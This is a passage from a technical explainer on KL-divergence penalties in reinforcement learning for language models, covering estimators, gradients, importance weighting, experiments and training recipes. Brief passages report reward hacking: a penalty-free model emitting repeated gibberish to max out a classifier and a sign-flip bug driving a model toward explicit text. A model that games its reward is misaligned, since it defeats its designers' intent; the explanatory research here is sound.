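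However, k3 is a poor estimator when the policy rarely takes an action that the reference often takes. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the policy lands tails once in a million flips. The true divergence is 0.693 nats. Each head gives a k3 of 0.193, and each tail gives about 500,000. The expected value is correct, but almost any sample of a few thousand flips would contain no tails and give an estimate of 0.193.

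*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with a narrow bell curve as the policy and a wide one as the reference. The true divergence was 1.134 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, the average of k3 was between 0.66 and 0.98, with standard deviations from 1.5 to 26.7, while the average of k1 was always within 0.01 of the true value. The variance of k3 is infinite in this example. With a finite set of tokens that all have positive probability, the variance is finite but can be very large.

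More computation can also reduce the noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimate, which averages the log-ratio over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a version restricted to the most probable tokens.

### From values to gradients

An estimate k of the KL can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. The full gradient of its expectation is E_π[ k ∇log π ] + E_π[ ∇k ], by the same product rule as for the penalised reward.

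Subtracting k from the reward, with k treated as a constant, gives only the first term of the gradient. Adding k to the loss gives only the second, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed and ignores how the parameters affect which texts are sampled. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that several open-source projects use the second term as if it were the whole gradient.

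In every case, the resulting gradient is an average of ∇log π multiplied by some coefficient, and the correct coefficient is ℓ.

When k1 is in the reward, the coefficient on ∇log π is ℓ, so the gradient is correct by the frozen-penalty argument. When k1 is in the loss, differentiating it removes π_ref and leaves ∇k1 = ∇log π. The coefficient is then 1 for every response, so the average gradient is zero. For each sample, adding β × k1 to the loss has the same effect as subtracting β from the reward. The term therefore acts like a badly chosen baseline, adding noise to the gradient without penalizing divergence from π_ref.

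The chain rule gives ∇k2 = ℓ ∇log π, so k2 in the loss multiplies ∇log π by the same coefficient, ℓ, as k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the two are interchangeable when samples come from the current policy. In that case, k2 gives the right gradient for the KL penalty even though its average is not the KL. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model, derives the same result with the teacher as the reference.

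For k3 in the loss, the derivative of π_ref/π is −(π_ref/π) ∇log π, so the coefficient is 1 − π_ref/π. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves −E_π[ (π_ref/π) ∇log π ], the gradient of the forward KL divergence. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".)

With k3 in the reward, the coefficient is k3 itself, and the average gradient is ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π). The unwanted second term pushes the policy to increase the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Near the reference policy, the two terms almost cancel, leaving hardly any penalty.

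The table gives each coefficient for a response the policy produces ten times as often as the reference does and for one it produces a tenth as often.

| Estimate and place | Coefficient | π/π_ref = 10 | π/π_ref = 0.1 | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | ℓ | 2.30 | −2.30 | Reverse KL (correct) |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Zero |
| k2 in reward | ½ℓ² | 2.65 | 2.65 | Neither KL |
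| k2 in loss | ℓ | 2.30 | −2.30 | Reverse KL (correct) |
| k3 in reward | π_ref/π − 1 + ℓ | 1.40 | 6.70 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in loss | 1 − π_ref/π | 0.90 | −9.00 | Forward KL |

A positive coefficient pushes the response's probability down, and a negative one pushes it up. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes down the response that is too rare almost five times as hard as the one that is too common. This push gets stronger as a response gets rarer, which is a plausible cause of the training collapses described below.

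With k3 in the loss, the coefficient has the right sign, but it is too small for responses that are more common under the policy than under the reference, and too large for those that are rarer. It never exceeds 1, even if the policy gives an exploit half the time and the reference gives it once in a million, when the correct coefficient is 13.1. For responses that become too rare, its magnitude grows in proportion to π_ref/π instead of the logarithm of that ratio, so a single sample can cause a huge update.

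Liu and colleagues suggest considering a bounded coefficient, π − π_ref, when stability matters most. It comes from a squared-error penalty used for the MiniMax-01 model and is always between −1 and 1. However, it stays close to zero for rare tokens, even when their probability changes by a large factor. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gets a coefficient of about 0.001.

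The product rule also suggests a simple fix, which is to put the estimate in both the reward and the loss. For k3, the two coefficients add up to exactly ℓ for every sample. For k1, they add up to ℓ + 1, which is correct on average but noisier. The fix doesn't work for k2, because the sum gives the gradient of k2's average, and that average is not the KL divergence.

### Where k3 in the loss leads

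If the only goal were to match the reference, following the forward KL would lead to the same policy, but adding a reward changes the optimum. In the three-response example at β = 1, the learner would settle at (0.331, 0.225, 0.444) instead of π* = (0.400, 0.389, 0.211). It would give the highest-reward response more than twice as often as π* would, and score 0.415 instead of 0.559 on the penalised objective.

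Tang and Munos tested this on a problem with 100 actions and a known exact answer. When they only minimised the divergence from a target policy, the correct gradient reduced it as expected, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because noise moved the parameters at random. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy close to π*, and closer with more samples per step. The policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

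They also argue that k3 acts as a penalty in the loss only by accident. Its noise-reducing term, π_ref/π − 1, can be multiplied by any constant λ and the estimate will still have the right average. But in the loss, λ multiplies the penalty's whole average gradient, so there is no penalty at λ = 0, and at λ = 2 it is twice as strong as in k3, where λ = 1.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, by Yifan Zhang and colleagues, treats k3 more favourably. It identifies k3 with an "unnormalised" KL divergence, which can also compare distributions whose probabilities don't sum to one. This divergence adds the total of π_ref minus the total of π to the ordinary formula. For policies both totals are 1, so the two divergences have the same value. This gives k3's value a principled meaning, but it doesn't correct the gradient that a program gets by simply differentiating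 k3 on samples from the current policy. A designer may reasonably want a forward KL penalty, but Tang and Munos object that people who use k3 in the loss usually intend the reverse KL.

### Responses and tokens

So far each response has counted as a single action, which is also how Liu and colleagues set up their proofs. Real programs usually apply the formulas to each token and add up the results. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t. The gradient of the whole response's KL divergence is

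E_π[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) ∇log π(y_t) ].

Each token's coefficient in the policy gradient includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, because the choice of a token changes the contexts in which the policy chooses later ones. Earlier log-ratios can be omitted because their contribution to the gradient averages to zero and only adds noise.

A penalty in the reward includes the log-ratios of later tokens in each token's gradient, provided that the program sums rewards to the end of the response. Differentiating a per-token k2 loss leaves them out and gives only Σ_t ℓ_t ∇log π(y_t). k1 in the reward is therefore equivalent to k2 in the loss only when k2 is computed for the whole response, as half the square of the summed log-ratio.

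In the earlier two-step example, the reference picks L and R equally often, then takes the rewarded action half the time after L but only 1% of the time after R. Suppose the policy also picks L and R equally often, but then always takes the rewarded action. The penalty on the second step is 0.69β after L and 4.61β after R. The full gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of R is 0.98β, which pushes the policy towards L. The token-by-token gradient for the first choice is zero, because the policy matches the reference there.

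When k3 is applied token by token in the loss, its gradient at each position averages to that of the forward KL divergence, but the preceding text is sampled from π. The forward KL divergence between whole responses would need preceding text sampled from π_ref. Tang and Munos conclude that the token-by-token version doesn't produce even a partial gradient of any established divergence between whole responses.

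Applying k3 to a whole response instead creates a different problem. If a long response has become 10 nats less likely than under the reference, its coefficient is 1 − e¹⁰, or about −22,000, when it should be −10. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this kind of instability with k3 in the loss when training diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In the same tests, using k1 in the loss made the estimated divergence fall far below zero and the gradients grow out of control, while training with k2 stayed smooth.

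### Samples from an older policy

To save computation, PPO and GRPO often make several updates with one batch of responses, so every update after the first uses samples from an older policy, π_old. The importance weight w = π/π_old multiplies the whole reward signal, including any penalty in it. A penalty added to the loss as its own term must be weighted separately, and Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits this weight.

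The earlier example of drift, with a 90 per cent coin learning from the flips of an 80 per cent coin, shows how much this can matter. With a fair coin as the reference, the correct gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the log-odds of heads is 0.198. Without importance weights, k2 in the loss gives 0.337 and k3 gives 0.756. With k1, only the drift of −0.100 remains, so the penalty pushes the policy further from both the reference and the old policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* likewise reports that old samples generally bias k2 less than k1 or k3.

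Zhang and colleagues' correction multiplies k3 by w before differentiating. This also fixes the direction of the penalty:

∇(w k3) = w ( k3 + 1 − π_ref/π ) ∇log π = w ℓ ∇log π.

The average under π_old is the correct reverse KL gradient. DeepSeek adopted this weighted form of k3 for its V3.2 model.

The correction to k3 works only if the program differentiates the weight w as well as k3. If it freezes w, the result is the forward KL gradient again. Even when π_old equals π and w is exactly 1, the gradient of w is not zero, so replacing w with the constant 1 in the code removes the correction. For k2 the rule is the opposite, because freezing w gives w ℓ ∇log π and differentiating it adds an unwanted term.

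Liu and colleagues recommend a more general procedure, which is to find the coefficient that the loss would produce, hold it fixed, and treat it like any other reward, with the same weighting and clipping as in PPO. Clipping limits the weight's effect on an update. However, a token's weight corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the text before it, which still comes from the old policy.

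A missing importance weight affects the policies during training more than the final one. If training converges with exact gradients, the old and current policies become the same and the bias disappears. Using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL in the wrong direction even with fresh samples, so this error remains at convergence.

It can also make sense to leave both terms unweighted. Tang and Munos cite earlier work showing that a squared log-ratio penalty is the only one that keeps the optimal policy unchanged when the samples come from another policy. With β log Z as a baseline, the reward and k2 gradients cancel at π* for every sample, whichever policy produced it. They don't cancel if only the reward term is weighted.

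### Normalised rewards

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt from each reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Unlike a penalty in the reward, a penalty in the loss isn't divided, so its strength relative to the reward varies by prompt. If four of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is about a half, so the division roughly doubles the rewards and the penalty counts for about half as much. If only one is correct, the penalty counts for about a third as much.

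A penalty in the reward keeps its proportion to the reward, but can become far too large when the rewards are otherwise equal. If all eight responses are correct, they differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes those differences about as large as the usual gap between correct and incorrect responses. Liu and colleagues give the example of rewards that alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001, which normalisation turns into −0.87 and 0.87. They propose a minimum for the standard deviation.

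### Experiments on the placements

Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison of k1 and k3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. To avoid the normalisation problem, they used a baseline computed from the other responses to the same prompt and did not divide by the standard deviation.

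With k3 in the reward, training collapsed completely or partly at every β for both models. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05, where it performed much like a model with no penalty, and unstable at 1. The paper is inconsistent about which values in between were also unstable. With four updates per batch, Qwen collapsed at every β with k1 in the loss, and the drift in the coin example suggests why.

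Two placements were stable, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6.21 per cent on mathematics tests and 19.06 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama also scored higher with k1 in the reward, but its relative gain was larger on mathematics (15.94 per cent) than on the sciences (3.65 per cent). The evidence that k1 in the reward improves scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that a correct gradient helps mainly outside the training domain.

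To test whether the gradient was responsible, Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. Putting k1 in the reward alone was best on mathematics, and k3 in both places was best on the science questions. This is good evidence that k3 does better when its gradient is complete, but completing the gradient both reverses the direction of the KL divergence and adds each token's effect on later penalties. The study didn't include a run with k2 in the loss for each token, which would have separated these two explanations.

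Further experiments tested the same four placements with asynchronous training, in which the model keeps generating responses while it learns, so the samples can be about ten updates old. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, both with β = 0.005. None of the placements has a fully correct gradient in this setting, but training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. It was unstable with the other two placements and with no penalty. In further tests of the MATH model, k1 in the reward again did better than k3 in the loss.

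Tang and Munos found a smaller difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. At β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced nearly the same curve of training reward against divergence from the reference. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL divergence hardly differed.

The two results may be compatible. Shah and colleagues compared placements at the same β, but the same β can let the policy move further from the reference under one placement than another. They also found that a larger β lowered scores, so part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could come from a weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence, which avoids this problem, but they measured performance only on the training task. Neither experiment shows how the placements compare on new tasks at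 equal divergence.

The placements differed much more when the policy started far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. With k3 in the loss, the model made little progress. The correct token-by-token gradient reduced the divergence, and the full gradient, which includes later tokens, reduced it faster. So both the direction of the divergence and the later-token terms matter, at least when the penalty is the whole objective.

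Liu and colleagues compared the three formulas in the loss, using fresh samples and a much stronger penalty of β = 0.5. Their models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its 1.5-billion-parameter version. The table shows average scores on two groups of benchmarks.

| Training | 7B mathematics | 7B general | 1.5B mathematics | 1.5B general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
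| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, k1 in the loss behaved much like no penalty, although the 7-billion-parameter model suddenly drifted further from the reference late in training. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference and its rewards varied less than with k3. But k3 scored slightly higher on all four averages, and both scored far below training with no penalty.

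Liu and colleagues favour k2 for its stability and correct gradient. Their benchmark results don't show that it produces a better model, and at this β they mainly show that the penalty was too strong for the task. Shah and colleagues' finding that correct gradients give higher scores therefore doesn't hold in every setting. The two studies also tested different alternatives to k3 in the loss, since Liu and colleagues didn't train with k1 in the reward.

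Zhang and colleagues report higher scores for methods with corrected weights. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with responses of up to 8,000 tokens and tested it on AIME 2025, a competition for school students. One of their methods reached a best score of 52.1 per cent during training, compared with 40.6 for GRPO and 47.4 for DAPO, a related method with no KL penalty. But their methods also changed the clipping and used the learner's previous version as the reference, so we can't attribute the gain to the weights alone.

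Their results also don't clearly favor either direction of KL divergence. With correct gradients for each, the forward penalty did better on AIME 2024 and the reverse penalty on AIME 2025. If this holds more widely, the weakness of k3 in the loss may come less from its direction than from its missing weights and its omission of later tokens.

### Changes to training libraries

Liu and colleagues report that OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, has since adopted k2 in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes an option called "k3+" in another library, verl. It uses the value of k3 for monitoring, because that value is accurate and has low noise, and the gradient of k2 for training, because that gradient points in the right direction. This option still leaves out each token's effect on later penalties and needs importance weights when the program reuses old samples.

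Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and note that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. PyTorch's documentation page for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, now warns that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy being scored. For tokens from any other source, the function still returns non-negative numbers, so the output would not reveal the mistake.

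## The penalty in language-model training

In training code, the penalty is a few lines between generating text and updating the model. Developers have changed those lines several times since 2017, and many recent recipes leave them out.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and a reward model gives each finished response a single score. The program then runs the policy and the reference, a copy of the policy saved before reinforcement learning began, over the text without generating anything new. The code in Lambert's *Regularization* shows that one pass through each model gives the log-probability of every token in the response. Subtracting one set of log-probabilities from the other gives the log-ratios.

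The program turns these numbers into a reward for each token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program usually adds the score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over all the tokens. Suppose a response has four tokens and a score of 1.2, and β is 0.1.

| Token | log π | log π_ref | Log-ratio | Reward | Total reward from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.99 |
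| Second | −1.20 | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Third | −0.30 | −2.30 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Last | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The policy is about seven times (e²) as likely as the reference to write the third token, so most of the penalty falls there. That penalty also lowers the return for the first two tokens, because they led to a context in which the policy departs from the reference.

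Suppose the learner's baseline is 1.1 at every token. Without the penalty, all four tokens would have an advantage of 0.10, and the update would make them more likely. With the penalty, the advantages are −0.11, −0.09, −0.10 and 0.10, so the update makes the first three tokens less likely even though the response scored better than expected.

The program then updates the policy with one or more gradient steps on the batch, treating the penalties as constants. The updated policy generates responses for the next batch, and the program computes their log-ratios against the same reference. The penalty therefore requires keeping the reference model in memory as well as the policy, and running it over every response.

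### From melodies to GPT-2

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, used this kind of reward to improve a small network that wrote melodies. The network had learned from real music to predict the next note, but such networks tend to wander and to repeat themselves. Rules of music theory could correct this, but following the rules doesn't by itself make a tune good, and a learner trained only on the rules could lose what it had learned from real music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and gave the learner, for each note,

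r/c + log p − log π,

where r is the reward from the rules, p is the frozen copy's probability for the note and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives the penalised reward with β = c.

They compared this with a version that left out −log π. That version's reward is fixed, so its best policy is deterministic, and they had to add randomness after training to get varied melodies. Instead of policy gradients, all their learners used forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The same approach raised the share of valid molecules produced by a network that writes chemical formulas as text.

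Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They replaced hand-written rules with a reward model trained on people's choices of the best of four texts. GPT-2 learned to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* scaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference policy's texts had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The penalty coefficient β was 0.1 for news articles, so each nat of divergence reduced the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation of those scores. For Reddit posts, β was 0.03.

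"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the paper's style tasks, it also helps define the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy therefore acts as a second source of reward in these tasks, and would be needed even if the reward model measured style perfectly.

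### Adjusting β towards a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

The target for the cheerful style was 10 nats. If β is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 11 nats, then e is 0.1 and β rises to 0.101. If the divergence is 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. One update can't change β by more than 2 per cent, so doubling it takes about 35 updates at that rate.

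The controller adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target, so doubling every reward no longer moves the policy further from the reference in the long run. According to Lambert, the original PPO paper had a cruder version that doubled or halved β, and later practice returned to a small constant β or to none. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

### How close training came to the optimum

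To test the method on a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise positive product reviews and used its log-odds as the reward for a smaller model with 124 million parameters. Because they knew the reward, they could estimate π* directly by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). They could then compare the trained policies with the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence from the reference.

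As divergence increased, reward rose and the text became less natural. After 2 million training continuations, the policies were still well below the optimal curve, but longer training closed most of the gap. The optimal curve could not be estimated at large divergences. A typical response from a policy 10 nats from the reference is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the reference, so sampling from the reference rarely produces it. The formula for π* thus describes the policy that training approaches, but a run of normal length may stop well short of it.

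### Training without the penalty, and with the wrong signs

Trained without the penalty, the small model answered every prompt in the published samples with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the output more varied but no more sensible. Both policies had a mean reward of about 8, which corresponds to the classifier assigning a 99.97 per cent probability that the text was positive.

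A code change by Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. On its own, they write, such a mistake tends to end in gibberish. By their account, though, the bug reversed the penalty's sign as well, so the model kept writing natural language while optimising for the worst possible content. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

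Literally flipping both signs in r − β log(π/π_ref) gives −r + β log(π/π_ref), which rewards the policy for leaving the reference and should produce gibberish. The reported outcome requires −r − β log(π/π_ref). A likely explanation is that the bug reversed the whole penalised reward and then reversed the penalty back. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref exp(−r/β), which is the reference reweighted towards whatever people like least. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not affect the direction in which the reward pushed it.

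With the correct signs, the method worked well for style after only 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for the cheerful style and 86 per cent for the descriptive one. The summarising models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which kept their summaries accurate. They did this 71 per cent of the time with Reddit posts and 98 per cent with news articles.

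### InstructGPT and GRPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, kept the KL penalty and added another term to the objective,

γ E[log π(x)],

where x is ordinary text from the data used for pretraining and γ sets the term's weight. Lambert quotes the purpose, which was to fix worse results on public language benchmarks. The penalty had evidently not prevented that decline. One possible reason is that it measures divergence only on the responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so the model can change elsewhere without a charge. The added term trains the model directly on other kinds of text.

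The next major change was GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt, so it needs no separate network to estimate values. It also moves the penalty from the reward to the loss, using the k3 estimator. In the four-token example, the score would give every token the same advantage, and the penalty on the third token would affect only that token's update. As the previous section showed, putting k3 in the loss also gives the forward KL's gradient at each token. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the reference in the original set-up is a policy such as the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

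### Why recipes with checkable rewards drop it

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason with GRPO. Its rewards came from rules that checked the response's format and whether the answer was correct. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it might suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

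Much of Ziegler and colleagues' argument for the penalty does not apply when a program can check the answer. A learned reward model is reliable only for text like its training data, but a program that compares the final answer with the correct one works equally well however unusual the reasoning is. A checkable reward also defines more of the task, because the designer mainly wants a correct answer.

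The KL penalty grows when a model learns to reason at length, check its steps and start again. The model then has to write text that its reference policy would rarely produce, and the total divergence increases with the number of tokens.

DAPO and many other recipes therefore have no KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, says its team removed the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". A published formula can include the penalty even when training doesn't use it. The objective in *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, includes the k3 penalty, but the paper's settings list β as 0.0.

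The penalty is still standard when the reward comes from human preferences. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations used one as of 2026. GLM-5's general training stage combines rules with learned reward models, and the developers describe one kind of learned model as more vulnerable to reward hacking.

Removing the penalty can make training less stable, even with checkable rewards. Lambert and his co-authors tested this for TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0 for the final recipe.

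### What limits the policy instead

Most of these recipes still limit each update, usually by clipping. A token's importance weight is w = π/π_old. PPO drops the token's gradient if its advantage is positive and w is above an upper limit, or if its advantage is negative and w is below a lower limit. GLM-5's reasoning training uses a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.28.

In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show that a KL penalty towards the previous policy can exactly reproduce the gradient of PPO's clipping if the penalty's strength varies from sample to sample. The added strength is zero inside the clipping limits and jumps at the boundary to the value that cancels the reward's contribution to the gradient. On five simulated control tasks, clipping and the penalty gave indistinguishable training curves.

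However, the reference for this penalty moves, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total. If a token's probability can rise by 28 per cent in each batch before the gradient stops, it can rise about twelvefold over ten batches. Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, when w is exactly 1.

*Target Policy Optimization* trains small models from scratch, so they have no pretrained reference. Its GRPO baseline instead uses a KL penalty (β = 0.04) towards the policy that generated the batch. When the reward came only at the end of each task, removing this penalty made GRPO collapse, and its error rose during training. This supports keeping a learner that reuses its samples close to the policy that generated them, but it isn't evidence for a penalty towards a fixed reference.

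For language-model agents, even fresh samples can be unreliable, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. GLM-5's training discards any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. (Its report calls this limit β, but it is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) Lambert argues that in long tasks with tools, drifting from the program that generated the samples now causes more failures than drifting from the original model. In TMax, instability did not appear in conversations with fewer than five model turns and grew worse beyond ten.

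Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trains its Kimi models with another form of restraint. Lambert reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. But Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, describe the training of K1.5 and K2 as a series of KL-penalised problems. The two accounts of K2 are compatible if Lambert means a fixed reference policy, because the log-ratio in the Kimi loss that Huang and colleagues analyse compares the learner with its previous version.

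Small steps and early stopping also act as an implicit penalty, but anyone who trains for longer weakens it.

### Which models keep it

Published settings for the penalty vary by several orders of magnitude. The table lists penalties towards a pretrained or fine-tuned model and omits those towards the policy that generated the batch.

| Training | β | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | In the reward |
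| open-instruct, an open training library | 0.05 | In the loss |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | With resets of the reference |
| OLMo-2-7B, a public GRPO run | 0 | Divergence recorded but not penalised |
| TMax | 0 | Terminal agents |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | Reasoning with tools |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | None | Clipping and masking instead |

Values of the KL coefficient aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the scale of the rewards, on whether the program averages or sums over tokens, and on whether it divides rewards by their standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3.2, a prominent open model, keeps a KL term and estimates it with k3, corrected by importance weights.

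Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the full reinforcement-learning objectives of their current closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether training includes a KL penalty or how strong it is. The InstructGPT paper describes what OpenAI did in 2022, when its models learned mainly from human preferences, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI trains reasoning models now.

### Forgetting

When β is zero, nothing in the objective refers to the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that this allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning often avoids much of this loss even without the penalty.

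Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty and with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated skills. The models trained with GRPO improved at the new task while their old skills hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but it substantially weakened old skills, especially in mathematics.

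To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train fully many times. It first learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. In the second stage, it only had to name a digit of the right parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then measured forgetting by how well the network still recognised clothing.

In the toy network, the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the original network to the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL, the direction most penalties use, explained 93 per cent, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 per cent. For the language models, forward KL explained 71 per cent. People often quote the 96 per cent figure without saying that it comes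 from the toy network.

Two further tests strengthen the case that divergence causes forgetting, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also trained a network on the outputs of one that had learned by reinforcement, and it matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. The outputs a network learned to produce therefore mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

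Shenfeld and colleagues favour on-policy sampling as the explanation. A model trained on its own responses can only reinforce answers it already gives, and these tend to lie close to the original policy. Lai and colleagues had instead credited learning from wrong answers. To test the two explanations separately, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and the result was much like GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

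They also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient without a penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always succeed. With a flexible policy, this is the starting policy restricted to correct answers, which is also the limit of π* as β goes to zero. The proof treats training as a series of exact steps, each of which filters out the wrong answers and fits the policy to the rest.

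Ordinary gradient steps can take the model further from the original than necessary. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent and a wrong one 70 per cent. The closest policy that is always right gives the two correct answers in the ratio 2 to 1. If each answer has its own adjustable score, small exact gradient steps favour the more common correct answer, and the ratio is about 14 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99 per cent. The KL divergence from the original model is then 1.35 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.14 at that accuracy. A policy that always gives the rarer correct answer has a much larger divergence, 2.30 nats, and supervised fine-tuning could easily produce one if its labels contained only that answer. On-policy training thus stays fairly close to the original model without a penalty, but it can lose variety that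 a penalty would preserve.

These results don't measure what a KL penalty would have added, because the reinforcement learning runs didn't include one. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't explain why divergence on a new task damages old skills, and they haven't tested the largest models or learners that use older samples.

GLM-5's developers did meet forgetting at a large scale. Training for one goal after another gradually eroded skills from earlier stages. Their remedy was a final stage in which saved models from those stages act as teachers. The model writes a response to a prompt from a teacher's own training set, and each token's advantage is

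log( π_teacher / π ),

treated as a constant. This is a frozen KL penalty with β = 1, the teacher as the reference and no other reward. It counts only each token's own log-ratio and leaves out the effect on later tokens. GLM-5's developers thus removed the penalty from the reasoning stage to speed up learning, and later made it the whole objective to recover what the model had lost. We don't know whether a mild penalty throughout would have done the same job for less computation.

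### How much still depends on it?

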